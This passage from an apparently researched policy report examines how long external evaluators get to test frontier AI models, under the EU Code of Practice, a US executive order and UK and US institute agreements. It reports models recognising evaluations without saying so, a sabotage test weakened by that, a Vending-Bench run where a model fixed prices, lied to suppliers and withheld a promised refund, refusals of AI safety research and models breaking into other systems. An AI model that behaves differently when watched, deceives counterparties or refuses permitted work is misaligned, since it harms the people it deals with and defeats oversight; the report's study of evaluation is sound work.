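| Recognised a single interaction as an evaluation | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was thus better at recognising tests and less likely to mention it. An evaluator who only searched the transcripts for such remarks would have drawn the wrong conclusion. UK AISI made this comparison within its three days, but it lacked new sabotage tests that the model would mistake for real work. It warned that the model's ability to recognise tests might have affected its finding of no sabotage.

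UK AISI therefore published a negative result with caveats, while Apollo declined to give one. Publishing the result gives readers more information, including the recognition rates, but people may remember "no sabotage found" and forget the caveats. Neither choice shows how much time would have been enough. Apollo's decision is good evidence that its window was too short, but Apollo didn't say how much time it needed, so the decision isn't good evidence that 20 business days would have been sufficient.

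Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 in a scenario that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, sampling its activity at 50 random points in each response. An "activation oracle", a version of the model trained to describe such activity in words, found signs of recognition very often, including in responses that did not mention testing. When Anthropic altered the internal activity to suppress this recognition, the model almost stopped mentioning tests, but the oracle still detected recognition fairly often.

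An outside evaluator with black-box access could not run this experiment, however many days it had. Even with deeper access, the evaluator would need time, because Anthropic made the oracle from an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 itself.

Information from the developer can replace some of this work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI confirmed that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR assumed that such statements were true and did not verify them independently. Using this information saves a lot of time, but the evaluation then depends partly on the developer's word.

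### What is feasible in three weeks or less?

Evaluators with only a few days can still produce useful results if their tests are ready. UK AISI used part of its three days to measure how often Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research. The model refused 26% of the time, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic found a similar improvement in its own tests. UK AISI later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model as well as the early snapshot. The comparison was quick because UK AISI already had the tasks and could run all three models on them.

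An existing test may also reveal a fault that it wasn't designed to find. The company Andon Labs ran Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench 2, which is meant to measure how well a model can run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Andon Labs noticed that the model tried to fix prices with competitors, lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it did not send. Anthropic pointed out that the instructions had strongly encouraged the model to maximise profit. Working out how much this caused the behaviour would take further runs with different instructions.

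Sometimes an evaluator doesn't need access to the model, because the developer can run the evaluator's test itself. SecureBio's virology test, for example, is available to the major developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic ran it on Opus 4.6, which scored 48%, compared with an average of 22% for human experts. Having the developer run the test saves time and makes it possible to test every checkpoint, but outsiders have to trust the developer to run it properly and report the result.

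Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks of access can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. In that time, evaluators can use basic prompting and red-teaming, public benchmarks and shared collections of prompts, which give a rough idea of what the model can do. They usually lack time to design new methods, adapt old ones, build a scaffold for the particular model or repeat tests that failed. With more than about three weeks, they can do all of these and repeat successful tests often enough to get statistically reliable results. Charnock and colleagues expect this to uncover more hidden abilities and justify more confidence in the findings.

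Charnock and colleagues' account fits what METR said about o1-preview and Apollo about Opus 4.6, but it fits METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max less well, since METR repeated its main tests within two weeks. METR was asking a narrow question about a model similar to one it already knew, and it had a mature set of tasks. An evaluator that is new to a type of risk might need much more than three weeks. Charnock and colleagues also assume that staffing stays constant, so a longer period means more expert hours. Spreading the same hours over more weeks gives an evaluator more time for steps that must be done in sequence, but no extra labour.

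They suggest that a company that can't offer more time could partly compensate by sharing more information, which helps evaluators interpret their results faster. But they also point out that evaluators with little time may be unable to read and use a large amount of material. The form of the information probably matters too. METR could use OpenAI's answers to a short list of questions within days, whereas reading full reports and transcripts of the company's internal tests would have taken staff time away from METR's own testing.

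## Does more time change what evaluators find?

More time probably changes what evaluators find, but no published study appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would give two equally skilled teams the same checkpoint and query limits, let one work for a week and the other for four, and compare their reports. The existing evidence comes from a few models that evaluators examined more than once, and from experiments that varied the scaffold or computing budget. A model's scores often rise when evaluators put more work or computing power into a test, but it is less clear how often evaluators need more days to do this.

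### Models that evaluators studied more than once

An anecdote about GPT-4 supports longer testing. A person familiar with the work said that tests had uncovered dangerous capabilities two months in, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, which summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report. Two months is about 40 business days, so a 20-day window would have closed well before the discovery. But the summary doesn't specify the capabilities or whether anyone had been looking for them from the start. If a specialist joined in the eighth week and quickly found the problem, bringing in that specialist earlier would have helped as much as a longer test.

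o1-preview's scores in METR's tests were still improving as METR worked on the scaffold, so a longer test would probably have raised them further, though by how much is unknown.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) is evidence on the other side. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It had measured GPT-5 with Triframe, a scaffold in which copies of the model suggest several actions and rate them before one is taken. METR then tested Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex, the coding tools made by each model's developer. If METR's scaffolds had been limiting the models' performance, these heavily optimised tools should have raised the scores.

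Using Claude Code or Codex made no measurable difference. METR resampled its results many times to allow for chance, and Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, while Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. METR also raised the budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

In this case, a good deal of extra effort would have gained an evaluator almost nothing. But METR started from mature scaffolds (it originally developed Triframe for o1-preview), and an evaluator with a cruder one might have gained much more. The developers' tools were also at a disadvantage because they are designed for a human user who checks in. GPT-5 ended many runs by offering further help, though no user was present. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at less than an hour using Codex and about 2 hours 42 minutes using its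 own scaffold. An evaluator with time to try only Codex would have badly underestimated that model.

Extra checking can also change a score without changing the conclusion. Excluding the faulty tasks raised METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about 28%, but it raised the estimate for GPT-5 just as much, so the new model's lead over the old one stayed the same. An error that affects both models equally is tolerable when measuring how much a model has improved, but it matters more when judging whether the model has crossed a fixed danger threshold.

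Sometimes a later test finds more because the developer has changed the model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview than the institute's first report did. The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for the model to attack. It completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

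According to The Decoder, OpenAI has said that the checkpoints it tests are nearly identical to the final models. That may well be true of its late checkpoints, but the experience with Mythos Preview suggests that evaluators shouldn't assume it. A developer that allows more testing time by handing over an earlier checkpoint may be giving evaluators a weaker model.

### How scores rise with computing budget

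The best controlled evidence concerns computing budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers mostly from UK AISI, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. When a run grew too long for the model's working memory, the scaffold replaced the earlier steps with a summary. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and a task counted as solved if any answer was right. The table shows the average gain from the usual budget to the larger one.

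| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
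| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The margins of error on the two large gains are nearly as wide as the gains themselves, and the FrontierMath test used only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means between one and two more problems solved. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the comparison starts from the large budgets evaluators already give models on them. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and UK AISI suspects that extra computing helps little where a model can't check its own work.

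In hacking tests, a model can often check its own work, because an attack either succeeds or fails. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. UK AISI later estimated the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The higher figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite took an expert 12 hours as of May 2026. Even so, a government that saw only the lower estimate could seriously misjudge the risk.

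The difference also grows with newer models, which make better use of a large budget. An evaluator that keeps the same budget from year to year can compare models fairly but will probably miss more of what each new model can do. UK AISI keeps the 2.5 million limit in its trend estimates to keep models comparable, and acknowledges that this understates the models' abilities.

A larger token budget does not necessarily require a longer testing window. UK AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that models working on TerminalBench used about 7.3 million tokens in 3.3 hours. At that pace, a run of 50 million tokens would take almost a day. If the developer lets an evaluator run many tasks at once, the full set might also take about a day. But every repeat after a bug or a new checkpoint takes another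 day, and an evaluator with three days can complete perhaps two rounds.

Several short parallel runs cannot always replace one long run. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting runs this way worked worst on tasks where the model builds on its own earlier changes to a computer system, as in software work.

An evaluator can tell from its own data whether it stopped too early. If the success rate is still rising when the tokens run out, the reported score is a lower bound. In the hacking tests, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

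### How scores depend on the scaffold

Building and adjusting scaffolds is harder to speed up than computing, because people have to do it. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, using a benchmark of general assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder of two levels, the accuracy gap between a model's best and worst scaffolds was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 for GPT-5.5.

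Starace left out attempts affected by a software fault that mainly hit two of the scaffolds. If those attempts count as failures, the gap falls from 28 points to 14. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that an evaluator can't know in advance how much the scaffold will matter for a new model. Starace had predicted that the scaffold would matter less for more capable models, but the results did not support this.

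Starace also notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its research on time horizons. That would take one engineer 10 to 15 business days, or half to three-quarters of the EU's 20. This is a rough guide at best, since METR was doing research rather than working to a launch date. Still, it suggests that serious scaffold work does not fit into three days unless several engineers can share it.

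### An illustration: finding a rare behaviour

Suppose a model does something dangerous in an average of one in every 1,000 runs of a test, and the evaluator always notices. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. With 300 runs the chance is about 26%, and with 3,000 runs it is about 95%.

If the developer's query limit allows 300 runs a day, the evaluator needs one day for the smaller test and ten for the larger. If the developer raises the limit tenfold, the larger test also takes one day, so in this case a higher limit fully substitutes for more time. Money would probably not be the obstacle, since 3,000 runs would cost about $30,000 at UK AISI's average of $10 for a long hacking run. But those runs could use up to 150 billion tokens, so the developer's willingness to provide the capacity matters a lot.

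The same arithmetic applies to a test that finds nothing. After 3,000 runs without an incident, the evaluator can rule out only incident rates above about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.1%, a product that handles billions of requests would still have many incidents.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted behaviour. They find that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so they can forecast this maximum for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. An evaluator could use such a forecast to replace some testing, provided that the test queries resemble those the model will receive in use.

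The illustration also assumes that the test can provoke the behaviour at all. If it can't, for example because the model always recognises that it is being tested, a higher query limit won't help.

### What can replace calendar time?

Higher query limits and larger computing budgets help most when the evaluator already has a good test and only needs to run it more often. More staff can help with other work that doesn't have to happen in a fixed order. Two engineers can try different scaffolds on the same model at the same time, and several readers can divide the transcripts between them.

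A developer that already knows which scaffold suits its model could spare the evaluator days of trial and error by sharing that information. Before METR completed its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. But a developer may not know which scaffold works best if its staff tuned the model for ordinary customers and never tried to find out how well it can attack a network.

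Deeper access can save time too. An evaluator who receives a version of the model without its usual refusals doesn't have to spend days getting around them before measuring what the model can do. But Charnock and colleagues doubt that one form of access can fully replace another. A backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, is very hard to find through prompts and outputs alone, even for an evaluator who has all the training data. Extra weeks of the same access would probably not help much, since the evaluator would still have to find the trigger by chance.

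OpenAI's argument that automation speeds up testing is plausible for fixed sets of tasks that software can run and grade. It is less convincing for the dangerous-misuse tests that OpenAI had promised, which need custom datasets, further training of the model and outside experts. According to The Decoder's summary, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had run these tests only on older, less capable models.

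Follow-up work is probably the hardest part of an evaluation to replace, because evaluators often don't know what to test next until they see the first results. For example, a model may fail in a way that looks fixable or do something nobody expected.

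## Does EU law guarantee evaluators 20 business days?

No, the AI Act sets no minimum testing time. The figure of 20 business days comes from the Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily and which gives the figure only as an example of adequate time, but some papers on AI evaluation describe it as a requirement. Still, a signatory that gives evaluators much less time may have to justify this to the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

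### What the Code promises

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what signatories will give the teams that evaluate their models, including access, information, computing power and time. They led the independent experts who drafted the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Under Appendix 3.4 of that chapter, teams get time "to competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests, as appropriate for the risk, the method and the method's novelty. The drafters then give an example: for most systemic risks and most ways of testing for them, they consider 20 business days or more to be suitable. (A systemic risk is, roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.)

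Signatories therefore commit to giving enough time for competent work, and 20 business days is the drafters' estimate of what that usually takes. The wording supports this reading, because the drafters introduced the 20 days with "for example" and not with "including", which introduces a minimum under the chapter's glossary. They used firmer wording for some other periods, as the table shows. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and a Model Report is the document in which a developer describes a model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office.

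| Subject | Period | Room for departure |
|---|---|---|
| Time for teams to evaluate a model | At least 20 business days | An example, suited to "most" risks and methods |
| Public call for external evaluators | 20 business days | An example of an early search |
| Model Report to the AI Office | By the time the model reaches the market | Up to 15 business days later, if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith |
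| First report of a serious cybersecurity breach | Within five days of learning of the model's involvement | Exceptional circumstances |
| Delaying an evaluator's publication of findings about a released model | At most 30 business days | Longer if exceptionally necessary |

The public call, a period for finding evaluators, is easy to confuse with the testing period because both last 20 business days.

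The softer wording still limits which periods developers can choose, because the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk. Three days would be too short if evaluators could not do competent work in that time, and a new and difficult method could require more than 20 days.

The 20 days also cover the whole job from design to analysis, some of which evaluators can do without the model, so they may have access to it for less than 20 days. Suppose an evaluator spends five business days adapting its tasks on public models, ten testing the new model and five analysing the results. On a literal reading, it has had its 20 business days, with access to the new model for only ten. An evaluator could object that much of the adapting and debugging has to happen on the new model, but the text does not settle the point.

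The Code of Practice also leaves out other details that a guaranteed minimum would need. It does not define a business day, require the days to be consecutive, or specify how many of them evaluators must have with the final checkpoint. It does set a deadline, since signatories must complete a full risk assessment, including these evaluations, before they place a model on the market.

Appendix 3.5 applies the adequate-time provision to independent external evaluators and refers back to Appendix 3.4, so the 20-day example covers them as well as the developer's own staff. Evaluators who could read or alter an unreleased model's parameters may first have to pass a background check, which could use up some of the time before launch.

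Neither the chapter nor its chairs' public statement explains why the drafters chose 20 business days. In the statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs describe nine months of work and several rounds of drafting, with comments from developers, civil society and independent experts. They mention difficult trade-offs but not this figure. The figure is probably a negotiated judgment about how much time evaluators need, since no study had measured that.

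Twenty business days is at least in a plausible range. It is a week longer than Charnock and colleagues' three-week threshold for more thorough testing, and a little shorter than the 23 to 28 business days for all of the UK AI Security Institute's tiers. The chairs recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, and a review could change the number or make it binding on signatories.

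### Two exceptions to external testing

Signatories must have external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk unless an exception applies. The Code lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Exceptions apply to each risk separately, so a new coding model might need external testing for cyberattacks but not for manipulation.

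A developer can do without external evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. This has three conditions:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
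- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would foreseeably make the new model materially more dangerous.

The developer makes this judgment itself and justifies it in the Model Report. The exception will probably be hard to use for a new flagship model, at least for risks that grow with general ability, because a flagship usually scores higher than its predecessor. It suits minor updates better, much as METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max mainly by comparison with GPT-5.

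A weakness of this exception is that the reference model need not have had any external testing. It can be a model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A newer model can serve as the reference once the developer has completed a full risk assessment and sent the AI Office a report, but the developer may have used the same exception in that assessment. The developer could then compare each release with the previous one, and small gains could add up to a large one without any external testing. Samwald and colleagues require a safety margin for uncertainty, which reduces this problem, but they do not require a comparison with the last externally tested model.

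If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. By then the public may have been using the new model for some time.

The other exception applies when a developer fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer must have searched early, for instance through the public call, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. A qualified evaluator has expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and agrees to protect any confidential commercial information it needs to see. A developer could well find that the few suitable organisations are all busy.

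The case is harder if a developer finds qualified evaluators but offers them only three days, and they refuse. On a literal reading, the developer has failed to appoint anyone. But signatories also agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A search on unworkable terms would probably not serve that purpose.

### From the AI Act to the Code

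Following the Code's Safety and Security chapter is one way for developers of the most advanced models to show that they meet their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, but the Code is not itself law. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories that follow it have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance.

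Signatories are not presumed to comply with the Act, though. According to the Code's objectives, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The drafters wrote a presumption into one measure, on how a company divides responsibility for risk among its managers, but not into the appendix on testing time. A signatory that gives evaluators 20 business days therefore has a good argument, but no certainty, that it gave them enough. If it gives them only eight, it has to argue that eight were appropriate. It must also record its key decisions on risk assessment so that it can show them to the AI Office on request.

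Even then, the Commission enforces the Act rather than the Code. To fine a company over a short testing period, it would presumably have to show that the company had breached a duty under the Act, and allowing less time than the 20-day example would be only part of the evidence.

The European Commission lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the 20-day figure. Meta did not sign and complained that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list either.

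Companies that do not sign the Code must still comply with the Act, but without the legal certainty that signatories get, as Reuters pointed out in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta could therefore try to show that it assesses risks adequately with a different testing period, or perhaps without external evaluators, though the Commission might still measure it against the Code. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If that is right, the 20-day example has some weight even for companies that rejected the Code.

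Evaluators have no enforceable right to 20 days. The developer chooses its evaluators and answers to the AI Office for how it treats them. An evaluator with too little time may be able to report this confidentially. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a whistleblower tool for people "working with" developers, which seems broad enough to include outside testers. But such a report would not extend the testing period or delay the launch.

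### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now request documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations and order corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

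The EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those built into regulated products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that this delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The law firm Sorainen reports that in July 2026 the Commission adopted detailed rules for its own evaluations of models, including through an API. The Commission could use this power to examine a model that outsiders had tested only briefly.

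So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and Borak (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, but put its safety questions only to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know what level of access developers give to external evaluators. Testing time would be a natural part of the answer, though Euractiv does not mention it.

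In October, Virkkunen again listed "external evaluation" among the subjects, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The report named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and linked the requests to incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. The Commission later asked both companies for more detail. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that these questions concerned the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the companies' changes to their safety practices. Evaluators' timetables may therefore be a fairly low priority.

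None of these accounts mentions a fine, or a finding that a developer gave evaluators too little time. The Commission can take several steps before that point. A company that ignores a request receives another, and after that it risks a fine for failing to answer. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier warned in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall over a short testing period alone seems very unlikely.

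Staffing may limit how closely the AI Office can check such details. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who put the AI safety team at 38 people and the regulation and compliance team at 34. The Code's chairs had wanted 100 in the safety unit. In November 2026, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results.

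The Commission does not seem to have published an interpretation of the 20-day figure. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence rather than the time they need. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that aims to make companies apply the Code consistently. The taskforce would be a sensible place to agree on how to count the days and whether they include preparation without the model.

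### How recent releases compare

Most published testing times for models launched since August 2025 are well below 20 business days. The clearest evidence comes from two signatories' survey answers. The longest continuous access that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 was at most 15 business days, as was the longest that Google DeepMind reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

METR's access to GPT-5 came closer to 20 business days, but this case is a poor test of the Code. METR received the first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, the day the Commission published the Code, and OpenAI released the model five days after the Act's duties began to apply.

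Other releases may have met the benchmark without the public knowing. A Model Report has to describe the access and other resources that external evaluators received, which should include their time, or else the evaluators must send that information to the AI Office. Developers publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary has to describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but the Code does not require it to include the length of testing.

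Even the AI Office may learn how long evaluators had to test a model only after its launch. A developer that uses the 15-day extension first sends an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model and any major changes in the risk landscape. It can leave the description of evaluators' resources for the full report, so the AI Office might not find out that the testing period was too short until three weeks after the public started using the model.

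A short access window is also weak evidence of a breach, even when its length is known. The developer may have relied on an exception for that risk. Its evaluators may have prepared and analysed their tests outside the window, or had several separate periods of access that would not be counted in an answer about continuous access. The developer can also reuse parts of earlier assessments that still apply. A published figure may describe only one of several evaluators. For example, the figure for SecureBio's biology tests of GPT-5.5 does not show how long anyone had to test the model's hacking skills.

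Reusing old assessments is reasonable for a minor update but less so for a model with new abilities. Preparing outside the testing window helps evaluators who run established tasks, as METR does, but does little for those who need to design new tests in response to what they see.

For that reason, an evaluator's own account of what it could not finish is probably better evidence than the number of days. Apollo Research, for example, decided not to assess Claude Opus 4.6 formally. Anthropic has signed the Code, whose central commitment on timing is to give evaluators enough time for competent work. Apollo's statement does not prove a breach, since other evaluators may have covered loss of control adequately. But it would give the AI Office good reason to ask Anthropic who covered it and how much time they had.

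## What do the United States and the United Kingdom require or propose?

Neither country requires developers to give external evaluators a minimum testing time. An executive order of June 2026 comes closest in American policy, but it sets a maximum of 30 days, developers can decline to take part, and the access goes to the federal government rather than to groups such as METR. The two governments' own testing institutes rely on voluntary agreements with no published duration for testing. Three bills before Congress would require some form of testing, but they seem to focus more on who tests a model and who can block its release than on how long testing lasts.

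### A maximum of 30 days

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access to certain models. This access can last "up to 30 days" before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners".

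A developer that offers two days is therefore within the framework, as is one that offers 30. Summaries of the order can obscure this flexibility. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, refers to "a window of 30 days". Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the order's maximum access period is about as long as the EU Code's example of 20 business days.

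The 30 days also count back from the date the developer chooses for releasing the model to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, rather than from the public launch. The order does not require the developer to postpone that date if training overruns. Government testers may have more time before the public launch, but trusted partners will already be using the model during that time.

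The order covers only models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. On a literal reading, a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework.

Independent evaluators do not appear in the order. A developer and the government could perhaps select one as a trusted partner, but the stated purpose of giving trusted partners early access is to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, which does not fit the work of METR or Apollo Research well. The government's access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, so its findings may not reach other evaluators.

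An earlier draft of the order, which Trump declined to sign in May, had a 90-day review period, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, also lists the access period as one of two notable changes between the versions. Ninety days would have left time for slow work such as studies with human participants.

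The Congressional Research Service warns that the arrangement could miss risks if major developers decline to join, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short. It adds that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the technical work will get. Even when a developer offers 30 days, an agency with few testers might not be able to use the time well.

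### What happened to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The order rules out any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the controls as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's public version of Mythos 5. In practice, they ended public access altogether, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026).

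OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for general release. The preview and the clearance were eight business days apart, counting both end dates and excluding the Independence Day holiday.

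SecureBio, an external evaluator, may have benefited from those eight extra days before the public launch, since it assessed the model's biological safeguards after the preview had begun. But nobody had promised SecureBio this time, and the government could have cleared the model on the second day. OpenAI wrote that it had previewed its plans and the models' capabilities to the government before 26 June. It did not disclose whether federal testers had queried the model or how long they had been able to do so.

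Commentators from different political camps concluded that the voluntary programme was in effect a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argued that the order had established involuntary preapproval of frontier models. The more left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion, reasoning that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and interpreted the government's request in that light.

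Just Security, a law and policy journal, had argued that the administration could not lawfully require permits without authority from an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the order creates no duty to submit a model but leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. The government's leverage over Anthropic came from one of those powers.

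This leverage gives a company that fears losing a model after launch a good reason to allow federal testers the days they ask for, perhaps a better one than a voluntary code provides. But the government decides case by case how long to hold a model back, so evaluators can't plan around a fixed period.

Both episodes also took place before the agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August. They show how much pressure the government could apply in June and July, but provide little evidence of how the finished framework treats testing time.

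The administration has not published the framework. Conner found in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that this had not changed. The framework could contain a minimum testing period or require that testers get the final checkpoint, but evaluators outside government have no way to know. The order also gives nobody a right they could enforce in court.

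The Center for American Progress wants Congress to replace the system with public rules, including mandatory disclosure and judicial review whenever the government restricts a model. These safeguards would mainly protect developers and the public from arbitrary decisions. They would give evaluators more time only if Congress also wrote a testing period into the rules.

A separate agreement may bring in more private testers. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control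 standards and board reviews.

The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The December deadline applies only to hiring the auditors and doesn't set how long they will have with each model. That will presumably depend on the contracts, which could allow anything from year-round access to a brief annual visit.

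### Agreements with US CAISI and UK AISI

US CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, had voluntary agreements with developers well before the executive order. Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available to it for testing before deployment since 2024, and many other leading developers joined later, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank.

Under the first two agreements, the government was to receive major new models "prior to and following their public release", a phrase quoted by the Congressional Research Service. This wording sets no minimum testing time, so a developer that handed over a model the day before launch would have met the pre-release requirement. The week that US CAISI had with Claude Opus 4.6 was consistent with the wording. The Congressional Research Service also says the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the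 testing, so it is hard to find out how much time the centre usually gets.

It is unclear how these agreements fit with the executive order. The order lets the NSA decide which models are covered and names the Commerce Department only as one of several bodies to consult. US CAISI also tests for biological risks, so it would need a separate arrangement for any testing outside the order's scope.

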